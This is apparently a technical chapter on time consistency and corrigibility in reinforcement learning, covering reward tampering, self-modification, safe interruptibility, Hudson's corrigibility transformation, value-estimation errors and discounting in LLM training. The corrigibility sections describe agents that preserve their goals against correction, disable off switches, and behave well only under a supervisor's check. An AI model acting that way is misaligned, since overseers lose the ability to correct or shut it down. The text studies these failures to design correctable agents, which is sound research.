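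The diagrams leave out some arrows, and each omission is an assumption about the reward function.

The rule is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour. This assumption fails if others can inspect the rule and respond to it. Any kind of current-reward agent might then adopt a more cooperative rule to persuade others to work with it.

A reward function is uninformative about the world if knowing it doesn't help predict what will happen next. If knowing it does help, an agent that anticipates changes to its reward function may alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores such changes avoids this problem because it plans as if it would never see the later reward functions.

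The reward depends only on the state, meaning where the rocks and diamonds are, and not on which reward rule is in force at the time. A rule that also subtracted a point for every step spent under a different rule would break this condition, and would give even the agent that ignores rule changes a direct reason to avoid the user.

Under all three assumptions, the only goal an agent that anticipates changes can have for its reward function is to preserve it. It wants any action that is optimal under a later reward function to be optimal under the present one too, so it could accept a change that didn't affect its behaviour. An agent that ignores changes has no goal for its reward function, provided the function is private and depends only on states. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions often won't hold completely. They also don't recommend one agent in every case, because an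 agent that protects its reward function from accidents will also protect it from the user.

### Planning for a correction

A third design lets the agent expect corrections without resisting them. The agent maximises the reward function its designers intended, which it doesn't know, and treats what the user tells it as evidence about it. Suppose the courier thinks each office is equally likely to be the right one and earns 8 points for choosing correctly. The side door is worth 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3, while the front hall, where it will learn which office is right, is worth 8.

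This agent has a single fixed objective and an unknown fact to learn, so its problem is a POMDP and the time-consistency guarantee holds. Its plan contains a branch for each thing the clerk might say. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy is also time-consistent, and it visits the user as soon as possible to be corrected.

In this design, however, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's messages relate to it, and the designers have to specify that relationship. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. An agent that values information may also obtain it by unwelcome means, such as forcibly interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent follows the rule that would have resulted if it had acted on a fixed, harmless policy,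 such as going to the user and staying there. The designers then don't have to specify how messages relate to the intended reward, but the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found the conditions under which it holds.

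In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, given everything that has happened so far. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. Three agents differ only in how they evaluate the future.

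| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its future actions to come from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Rewrites its utility function |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will really have | Keeps its goals |

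The hedonistic agent can switch to a utility function that gives 1 to everything. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value possible. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command instead of a move, and uses the command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

The ignorant agent predicts the same future behaviour for itself whichever modification it makes, so it values all modifications equally. It might replace its policy with a terrible one just because it broke a tie that way.

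The theorem about the realistic agent uses a version of the replacement argument.

1. The first policy is optimal by the first utility function, when the forecast takes every modification into account.
2. Suppose that at some step the agent installs a next policy that would act worse, by the first utility function, after some observation it could receive.
3. Keeping the first policy would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one.
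4. Installing the worse policy was therefore not optimal, so the agent would not have done it.

The same reasoning applies at each later step, so every policy the agent installs acts optimally by the first utility function on the histories that actually occur. As with the courier in the yard, such a policy might act badly after a history that its own behaviour rules out.

Omohundro's conclusion therefore requires that the agent foresee what a modification will do to its behaviour and judge the result by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when both conditions hold, but they mean harmless by the agent's first utility function. They note that if the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist attempts to fix it. If the designers meant it to change as the agent learned about human values, a realistic agent will want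 to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program hacking the chessboard software, which changes the input to its utility function but not the function itself.

A realistic agent anticipates future changes to its behaviour, and an ignorant agent ignores them. The 2016 paper treats ignorance as a defect because the agent may break itself, while the 2021 paper treats it as a way to make an agent correctable. Both papers describe the same property, since an agent that ignores future changes to its behaviour will neither resist its operators nor guard against accidents.

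### Which learning algorithms ignore interruptions

The learning algorithm usually determines which of these agents training produces, without anyone choosing explicitly. Interruptions are the clearest case. Although an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions and leaves its reward function unchanged, it raises the same question of whether the agent plans around a future in which something else controls its behaviour.

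In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time a trip takes, going outside is now worth only 0.5 on average. The operator intended the shutdowns to protect the robot from the rain, but they also teach it to stay indoors.

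"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during training, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. To allow this, the paper treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy rather than as an event in the environment. The probability that a request to interrupt succeeds must start below 1 and rise towards it gradually, because an agent that is always stopped at the same place never learns what lies beyond it.

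Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning bases them on the best action in the next state, while Sarsa, an otherwise similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next. An interruption changes the action the agent takes, but not which action is best.

Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample for Sarsa has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or move to the second state and earn 1. Without interruptions, it can then keep earning 1 at every step, so moving is worth 2, while staying for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If operators interrupt at least half the time in the second state, forcing an action worth 0, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, where the last 0.5 is the most that all later steps can add. Sarsa learns this lower value and stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts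 it. Q-learning learns the value 2 and still moves. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in general and that Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by making its update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different action. They also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, but they leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be safely interruptible.

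Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. They tested four algorithms, including both versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and moves towards those that collect more total reward.

Two of their tests use small gridworlds adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can step on a bottle of whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its moves become random and it has trouble reaching the goal. After 100 million training steps, the policies behaved as follows.

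| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the executed next action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both the supervisor and the whisky correctly, because an algorithm either takes account of modified actions or doesn't, and the designers want it to ignore the supervisor's modifications but not the whisky's. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get both results by choosing which effects to present as modified actions and which as ordinary changes of state. If the whisky's effect is presented as part of how the world responds, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. But if shutdown is presented the same way, as a move to a state in which the agent is off and earns nothing, Q-learning has an incentive to disable the switch.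 It accepts interruptions only because the designers present them as modified actions.

Leike and colleagues had guessed that the algorithms would divide into off-policy ones such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy ones such as Sarsa. The table counts against this, since the second algorithm is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning. The difference depends instead on the quantity the algorithm estimates. An estimate built from the actions the agent would have chosen leaves out the modification, while one built from the rewards that followed includes it. In a further test, a supervisor first checked the agent's behaviour in simulation, and only the evolution strategy learned to behave well under the check and differently afterwards.

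By the same reasoning, a policy-gradient method that credits each action with the rewards that followed it should behave like the evolution strategy. If going outside often leads to a shutdown, that action gets less credit, and the agent learns to go outside less. Neither paper tests this directly.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

Making an agent blind to interruptions works only if it doesn't learn that they are part of the world, which seems hard to ensure in a capable agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a reward that makes an agent accept corrections even though it fully understands them. The method starts from any ordinary goal and changes it in four steps.

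1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any update that arrives through an approved channel. Rejecting costs nothing and really works.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the return it would get under its original goal if it took that action and rejected updates.
3. That prediction becomes the reward for the action, whether the agent accepts or rejects, and the agent gets a small bonus for accepting.
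4. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time, with γ = 0.

In the courier's problem, with a bonus of 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Choice at the depot | Return under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Front hall, reject the clerk's rule | 8 | 8 |
| Front hall, accept it | 0 | 8.5 |
| Side door, reject | 7 | 7 |
| Side door, accept | 7 | 7.5 |

Under the original goal, the courier already has no reason to use the side door, because it can refuse the new rule at the front without penalty. The transformed reward makes refusing slightly worse than accepting, so the courier goes through the front hall and accepts the correction.

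The method needs both the option to reject and the one-step horizon. Without the option, the predictions would include the loss from being corrected, and the courier would take the side door to get a higher immediate reward. With the option but a two-step horizon, the courier would add up transformed rewards over both steps. Accepting at the front would earn it 8.5 and then at most 0.5 by its present standards, because after the correction it goes south. Rejecting would earn it 8 and then 8.5 for going north, so it would reject, for a total of 16.5 instead of 9. An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to later steps, so the loss of future reward from a correction doesn't affect its choice. It still takes long-term consequences into account, because the predictions include them. It also can't gain by manipulating its own predictions, because the reward arrives after it has chosen and before it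 acts.

The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives. It therefore has no reason to provoke updates, whereas it would if it earned points for each one.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, by which he means that the agent's best actions would stay the same if approved updates could never take effect. Until the first update signal, the agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't reward its own preservation for its own sake, and that the agent's goals affect the world only through its actions. It also assumes that interfering with the channel requires some sacrifice, since the method doesn't penalise blocking updates when doing so requires none. The agent may still resist changes that arrive through other channels.

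Two gridworld experiments compare five agents: a standard one, two that earn a small or large extra reward for accepting an update, one that can't refuse updates, and one with the transformation. In the first experiment, the agent has to cross two squares to reach its goal, and each square shuts it down 90% of the time. One square gives an approved shutdown signal and the other an unapproved one. The agent can disable either signal by pressing a button, but it is meant to disable only the unapproved one and accept the approved shutdown. In the second experiment, the agent earns a point for each piece of fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it usually gets an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit from then on.

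| Agent | Accepts shutdown, both squares active | Accepts shutdown, unapproved square already off | Accepts update, much fruit | Accepts update, little fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Small reward for updating | 6.3% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Large reward for updating | 9.4% | 9.4% | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| Cannot refuse | 0.0% | 1.6% | 30.0% | 64.5% |
| Transformed | 89.1% | 92.2% | 97.7% | 95.0% |

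The transformed agent shut down nearly as often as it could, given that the signal comes only 90% of the time. Forcing acceptance isn't enough, because the agent that couldn't refuse still pressed a button to prevent the approved shutdown in 62.5% of runs with both squares active and 79.7% with only the approved one active. In the fruit task, the agent with the large reward often ignored a ripe fruit beside it and went looking for a supervised one to get updated.

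These results come from small networks on small boards, with 64 training runs in the first experiment and 32 in the second. The agents in the first experiment began with 512 episodes of practice in which they always refused shutdown, which probably helps explain why most of them kept refusing. The bonus for accepting shutdown was 8, much larger than the tie-breaker the theory requires, in a task where the reward for reaching the goal was 32. Hudson calls the results preliminary and recommends testing the method on language models.

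A commenter on an AI safety forum doubted that this method would be easy to apply. It suits algorithms that estimate a value for each action, such as Q-learning, but developers train language models with policy gradients, which don't need those estimates. The commenter also objected that someone must first learn the action values of the original, uncorrectable goal, which takes many steps of practice and may be safe only in simulation.

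Hudson's algorithm partly answers the point about policy gradients. A second output of the same network predicts the value of each action, assuming the agent rejects updates. The program samples several actions, averages their predicted values in proportion to their probabilities, and makes the actions that beat the average more likely. This is a policy-gradient update, but it depends on a predictor that standard policy-gradient training doesn't require. Errors in the predictor don't weaken the incentive to accept updates, because the program uses the same prediction for accepting and rejecting. They do affect how well the agent performs its task, and they can give it a reason to avoid the clerk again, for instance if the predictor wrongly expects the courier to lose points at the front hall even when it rejects the new rule. As training succeeds, the agent stops rejecting updates, so the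 predictor gets less and less data on what happens after a rejection. Hudson suggests making the agent occasionally reject an update at random, which means some of the operators' corrections would fail by design.

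## Approximate value functions and mismatched updates

The guarantee for exponential discounting requires exact values, but a large agent has only a neural network's estimates. One consequence appeared in Hudson's courier example, where an error in the predictor could give the courier a reason to avoid the clerk again.

A trained policy's choices may no longer be parts of one plan that was optimal from the start, even though the policy is a fixed rule. For example, it may walk from the depot to the junction and use the locker there every time, even if that was not the optimal plan at the depot. This failure is easiest to see in an agent that re-plans at every step from estimated values, because one can compare each plan with the next.

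### A route chosen and then abandoned

Suppose the depot and the junction now each have a locker, and using either one gives a reward of 4.5 and ends the job. Beyond the junction lie a corridor and then a lobby, where handing over the parcel gives a reward of 6. Walking gives no reward, and γ = 0.9. The courier knows the map, searches two steps ahead, and uses a learned estimate for the value of the place it would reach.

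| Place | True value | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Lobby | 6.0 | 5.5 |

At the depot, using the locker there is worth 4.5, using the junction's locker is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, and taking the corridor appears to be worth 0.81 × 5.9 = 4.78, so the courier sets off for the corridor. At the junction, using the locker is worth 4.5 and walking on to the lobby appears to be worth 0.81 × 5.5 = 4.46, so the courier uses the locker, which is worth only 4.05 when discounted back to the depot. It should have used the depot's locker for 4.5, but even finishing its mistaken plan would have earned 0.729 × 6 = 4.37.

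The two estimates are each off by 0.5 in opposite directions, so they are inconsistent. If the corridor were worth 5.9, the lobby one step later would have to be worth 5.9/0.9, or about 6.56. Suppose instead that the courier overrates the hand-over at 6.5 and its estimates are consistent, with 5.85 for the corridor and 6.5 for the lobby. It then prefers the corridor at both places (4.74 against 4.5, then 5.27 against 4.5) and completes the delivery, following the wrong plan throughout.

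Dropping a plan can also be the right choice. If the true reward for the hand-over were only 4, the courier would do better to switch to the junction's locker than to stay on a route worth 2.92.

### The cost of acting on a wrong estimate

A greedy policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) tightened an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas on how much value such a policy can lose relative to an optimal one. If every estimate is within ε of the optimal value, the loss in any state is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

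1. Take the state where the greedy policy loses most against an optimal one, and call that loss L. The best action there is a, and the greedy policy takes b.
2. The estimates made b look at least as good as a. Each estimate of what follows is off by at most ε and counts with weight γ. So b is really worse than a by at most 2γε, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards.
3. The agent does not act optimally afterwards, but from the next state on it loses at most L, which counts as γL.
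4. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, and so L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.98. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) paraphrases this as a 1% error in the value function causing at most a 198% error in the policy's value. Those percentages depend on the scale of the values. If an optimal policy is worth 1 and rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. If each reward is between 0 and 1, a return can be as high as 100, and a loss of 1.98 is small by comparison.

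A task with two states reaches the bound, although the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* suggest that it is probably loose, as it must be for most tasks. An agent in a waiting room can stay, with a reward of −2γε per step, or leave with a reward of 0 for a state where every later reward is 0. Both states have a true value of 0. Suppose the estimate is +ε for the waiting room and −ε for the outside. Staying then appears to be worth −2γε + γε = −γε, and leaving also appears to be worth −γε. In the numerical case, an agent that breaks the tie by staying loses 0.0198 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.98. It can always leave at the next step but never does, like the moving-window agent that never collected its reward.

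The bound matters for time consistency because it holds in every state, so it limits how much an exact planner could gain by taking over from the agent at any moment. In the earlier example, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum from the start could be 28 points short in a rare later state. A good average return doesn't rule out such a gap, but small errors in every state do.

Measuring ε directly would require knowing the optimal values. Singh and Yee suggest using δ instead, the largest mismatch between an estimate and the one-step-ahead calculation that should reproduce it, which gives ε ≤ δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 allows an ε of up to 1 and a loss of up to 198. For Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions, the bound on the loss is 2ε/(1 − γ).

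A policy can lose little value and still fail at its task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 200 steps away, and γ = 0.95, the goal is worth about 0.000035 at the start, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost no discounted value. A tiny estimation error is therefore enough to make an agent abandon a distant goal.

### Values that no single policy can earn

A Q-learning update, or backup, uses the highest estimated value at the next state, so it is correct only if the agent will take that highest-valued action when it arrives. A network with shared weights may have no setting of the weights that produces both the action being valued now and the later action that justifies the value. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call the resulting error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

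Their counterexample has four states in a row and no discounting. The agent starts in state 1. "Onward" moves it to the next state, and from state 4 it ends the episode with a reward of 2. "Stop" ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4. The agent's action values depend on only two adjustable numbers, x and y.

| State | Value of Onward | Value of Stop |
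|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8x | y |
| 2 | 0.8x | 0 |
| 3 | −x | 0 |
| 4 | −x | y |

Always going Onward would earn 2, but the agent can't do that because x would have to be positive to go Onward in state 2 and negative to go Onward in state 3. The best it can do is stop in state 1 and go Onward in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Setting x = −2 and y = 0.5 achieves this.

Q-learning doesn't find that setting. The reward in state 4 pulls x towards −2, which also gives Onward in state 3 a value near 2. The backup for Onward in state 2 then copies that value, which can only be fitted by pulling x towards +2.5, even though the value depends on x being near −2. Lu and colleagues show that when the agent explores at random half the time, training settles near x = −0.235 and y = 0.279. Stop then has the higher value in state 4 (0.279 against 0.235), so the agent misses the reward of 2 and earns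 0.3 in all.

Training in a particular order produces an outright reversal. Lu and colleagues note that if training starts with state 4, then moves to 3, 2 and 1, the learned value of Onward in state 1 is the full 2. Fitting each batch exactly gives x = 2.5 and y = 0.3. The agent goes Onward in state 1 and again in state 2, where Onward still has a value of 2. In state 3 Onward has a value of −2.5, so the agent stops and earns nothing. The reversal occurs without noise or any change in the weights during the episode.

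When Lu and colleagues block the inconsistent backups, Q-learning reaches the best policy the agent can express. The problem is therefore separate from ordinary estimation error, and they argue that more data or computation does not remove it. A larger network can represent more combinations of choices, but any network of fixed size has some combination it can't represent. They leave open how often this limit matters in practice. In *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020) report a related result that value iteration, which repeatedly applies backups to every state, can produce a value function that matches no policy.

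The remedy from Lu and colleagues is to store each value with the set of weight settings under which it would be true, which they call an information set. When a backup combines values, the program intersects their information sets and discards any combination whose intersection is empty. At the end, it picks the best remaining value at the start state and a weight setting that achieves it. They tested this on small grids with random features, where the start-to-corner route was worth far more than anything else. The classical methods produced policies worth zero in 9 of 10 runs on a 4 × 4 grid and in all 10 on a 5 × 5 grid. Their method came close to the global optimum.

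However, the number of sets can grow quickly, and checking whether a deep network can produce a given combination of actions is NP-hard. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the exact check with a penalty that encourages training targets to stay compatible and a search that maintains several candidate networks. Neither method makes the agent time-consistent in general, since the best policy a limited network can express still depends on the state from which the return is measured.

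### The missing discount factor

Actor-critic methods train an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate values. Standard implementations omit the factor γ^t from the actor's update for step t. This omission matters only when improving the actor's performance in some states worsens it in others.

Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, the agent moves from one state to a second with probability p, and there earns 1 with probability q. The shortened update pushes p up in proportion to γq and q up in proportion to p. Suppose γq and p were the partial derivatives of some objective with respect to p and q. Starting with both near 0, raising p to 1 and then q to 1 would increase the objective by about 1, while raising q first would increase it by about γ. The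 increase can't depend on the order, so no such objective exists unless γ = 1. With the discount factor restored, the derivatives are γq and γp, both orders give an increase of about γ, and the objective is the discounted return γpq.

The shortened update can also lead to the worst possible policy. Nota and Thomas construct a task in which γ = 0 and the agent must act with the same probabilities in every state. In the first state, one action earns 1 and the other loses 1. In the next state, the first action loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while the other gains 2 but leads to a loss of 100. With γ = 0, the critic estimates only the immediate rewards. The update weights both states equally, and the immediate rewards are larger in the second, so training moves the agent towards a total return of −99 when +99 was available. The correct update would ignore the second state and settle on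 the good action.

According to a version of the paper revised in October 2026, the theorem shows only that the update is not a gradient in general, and it still is one in some cases, such as one-step episodes. The theorem also does not establish what complete algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) do, because these improve a temporary objective on a fixed batch of data. All eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library leave out the factor, and only one of the eight original papers mentions it.

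Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, investigated why mismatched updates can work in practice. They trained PPO on simulated robots, with 30 runs for each setting. Their explanation depends on which return the practitioner wants to maximize.

If the goal is to maximize the undiscounted return, the actor update needs no γ^t factor, and the bias comes from the critic's discounting. Even so, "A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms" reports that critics with γ below 1 did better than critics with γ = 1, partly because distant rewards are noisy. But giving the critic extra sampled transitions to average over, which should only reduce noise, lowered performance at γ = 1 in four of six tasks. The paper concludes that long horizons also make it harder for the network to learn useful internal features.

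Ordinary PPO, which omits the γ^t factor, achieved a higher discounted return than the correct update in 8 of 12 tasks, even though the factor is correct for that objective. Zhang and colleagues suspected that late steps, which the correct update almost ignores, were helping the network learn features that it could use in early ones. They built a version with two outputs on a shared network. One output controls the robot and learns with the correct weights, and the other learns with the remaining weight, 1 − γ^t, and controls nothing. This version improved on the correct update in all eight tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five. They then reversed the sign of every reward after the step at which γ^t fell below 0.05. This made learning from the late steps misleading for the early ones, and ordinary PPO did much worse than the correct update in 10 of 12 tasks.

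Omitting the factor may even help time consistency. With γ = 0.99, the correct update gives an action at step 500 a weight of about 0.007, so training hardly corrects mistakes there, and re-optimising from that step could improve the policy a lot. Without the factor, every step has the same weight. If the network can handle early and late states without conflict, the resulting policy should be closer to one that is optimal from every step onward. Otherwise, it does worse at early steps, as in the tasks with reversed rewards. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient, on the ground that the discounted return rarely reflects what practitioners want.

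### Tasks that never end

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) makes a broader objection about continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. In these tasks, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. A network usually can't represent that policy, and, as with reactive policies, there may be no policy it can represent that is best in every state, in which case "the best representable policy" has no meaning.

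One can fix this by averaging the values over states, but the choice of weights matters. Weighting by start states favours a moment that a long-lived agent may never revisit. Weighting by how often the policy visits each state gives the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so it ranks policies by average reward, as Singh and colleagues found for reactive policies. Naik and colleagues recommend optimising average reward directly, and stress that Q-learning with a discount factor does not automatically do so. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 2 after five steps, and a small enough γ makes a greedy agent always choose the 1. The two goals agree when γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the task, and learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1.

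The objection to discounting doesn't apply to episodic tasks with a fixed starting distribution, where the expected return from the start ranks all policies. The best policy under that ranking can still change partway through an episode. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objection for large networks and adds that over long horizons, good and bad actions can become so close in value that an approximate learner can't tell them apart.

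### Noise or a push towards reversal

Random errors in value estimates are fairly harmless for a single choice. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) observes that if one action is much better than another, noise rarely hides the difference, and if they are nearly equal, choosing the worse one loses little value. Losses are significant only when the gap is about as large as the noise.

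Over several steps, though, noise produces reversals in a predictable way. Suppose ten routes are equally good, all remain open at the next step, and the estimates have independent errors. The agent takes the route with the highest estimate, which is probably an overestimate. If the errors are redrawn independently at the next step, that route has only a one in ten chance of having the highest estimate again, so the agent switches 90% of the time. If the errors carry over from state to state, it never switches. How often an agent reverses itself thus depends less on the size of its errors than on whether they persist. Switching between equally good routes does no harm in itself, but the agent loses reward if each switch wastes a step.

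Learned values can also be systematically biased. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) reports value overestimation in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans ahead and uses learned values beyond its planning horizon, and finds the errors significant in complex locomotion tasks. A uniform overestimate wouldn't change any plan. If the overestimate were larger for unfamiliar states, the planner would favour those states, then favour them less as it got close and its estimates improved.

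Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, studied how errors in a learned value function build up when it steers a language model's output. In their example, the correct output is a random string of *a*'s and *b*'s, and the value estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest symbol is *a*. With ε = 0.01, the model picks *a* with probability 0.5025 instead of 0.5. This adds about 25 *a*'s to a string of 10,000 symbols, or half a standard deviation, and about 400 to a string of 160,000, or two standard deviations.

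They prove that this accumulation disappears if the estimates agree with one another, meaning that they are the exact values for some other target. The error in the output is then no worse than the error in the estimates, however long the string. The courier that overrated the hand-over in both places had estimates of this kind. For estimates that don't agree, their method lets the program erase symbols with a certain probability and try again, which keeps the errors from growing with length for a broad class of mistakes. This works because the program can easily undo a symbol, whereas the courier can't get back the time it spent walking to the junction. Their goal is to sample from the right distribution, so the result bears on drift and only indirectly on changes of plan.

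Training adds another source of change. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, on Atari games, one gradient update changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how changes in the values and in the policy cause further changes in each other. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) discusses learners that never settle, oscillating between policies even when they could represent the optimal one. These changes occur between versions of an agent, so they would cause a reversal within an episode only if the agent kept learning while it acted. But they suggest that many of a value-based agent's preferences are so narrow that a small error could flip them.

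## Which failures occur in large-scale reinforcement learning

The courier changed its route because it used estimated values at every step. Developers train a language-model agent by having it attempt a job, grading the result, and adjusting its weights to make the text of better-graded attempts more likely. The trained model then generates text without using estimated values. The four failures can still arise, but they come from the grade, the information available to the model, or the limits of the training.

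### What current training optimises

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The reward is usually zero until the end, when a program or a judging model grades the answer.

In each turn, an agent writes an output, such as a command, and receives an observation, such as the command's result. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the objective as the expected value of R(τ), where τ is the complete record of the interaction and R is a single grade that arrives with the last token. For a coding agent, the grade may be 1 if the final program passes every test and 0 otherwise. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), these records run from 10 to over 100 turns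 and from 100,000 to a million tokens.

The training update is a policy gradient. It compares each grade with a baseline, an estimate of the expected grade, and reinforces the attempts that score above it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average grade as the baseline. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each grade and divides by the group's standard deviation, so every token gets a credit of +1.73 in a passing attempt and −0.58 in a failing one. PPO instead trains a critic to predict the grade from the text so far.

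Developers use both group comparisons and critics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the specialist models behind an open model family with GRPO, which compares several attempts per task. Cursor also compares several attempts per task when it trains its coding agent, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) present methods that use a critic and a single attempt per task. Both methods helped to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

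Most developers add penalties to the grade. A length penalty lowers the grade of long attempts. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, keeps the model close to a reference version. Avoiding these penalties can account for much of the gain in score during training. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model that specialises in knowledge work raised its score after penalties from 58.9% to 80.2%, while its plain task score rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the gain in the penalised score came from avoiding penalties.

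### Discounting

Nearly everyone who states a discount factor for this kind of training sets it to 1. Yang and colleagues say γ = 1 is common because episodes have finite length. Li and colleagues also use it, and *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents that operate simulated apps. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is to avoid penalising long answers relative to short ones.

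A smaller γ would all but erase the grade. Suppose a developer chose γ = 0.999 per token, and an early decision came 30,000 tokens before the grade. The grade would reach that decision with a weight of

0.999^30,000 = e^(30,000 × ln 0.999) ≈ e^(−30) ≈ 10^(−13).

With heavy discounting, the model would learn almost nothing about its early decisions. Keeping half the weight on a grade 30,000 tokens away would require a γ of about 0.999977, and the same γ would shrink a grade a million tokens away to about 10^(−10) of its value. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting with γ below 1 and raising it gradually, but rejects this for language models because the signal from the end of the response would fade exponentially and its scale would shift as γ changed.

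With γ = 1 and one grade at the end of the episode, the return from any point is that grade. The agent therefore maximises the same number at every token, so the replacement argument applies. The token or turn budget sets a fixed deadline, so the agent can't postpone its reward forever. Ma and colleagues add that a limited number of turns keeps the return finite without discounting.

Length penalties preserve consistency if they depend on the whole episode. Cursor's penalty rises with total effort x, which combines tokens, tool calls and turns, but ever more slowly:

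C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty for x units of effort is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Suppose an agent has spent 8 units and could spend 3 more on a check that adds 1.5 to its expected grade. The penalty would rise from 4 to 4.93, so the check is worth doing, both in the original plan and when the agent gets there. If the count of effort restarted at that point, the same 3 units would add a penalty of 2, and the agent would skip the check. Like the player who needs 10 points to win, the agent has to know its total so far.

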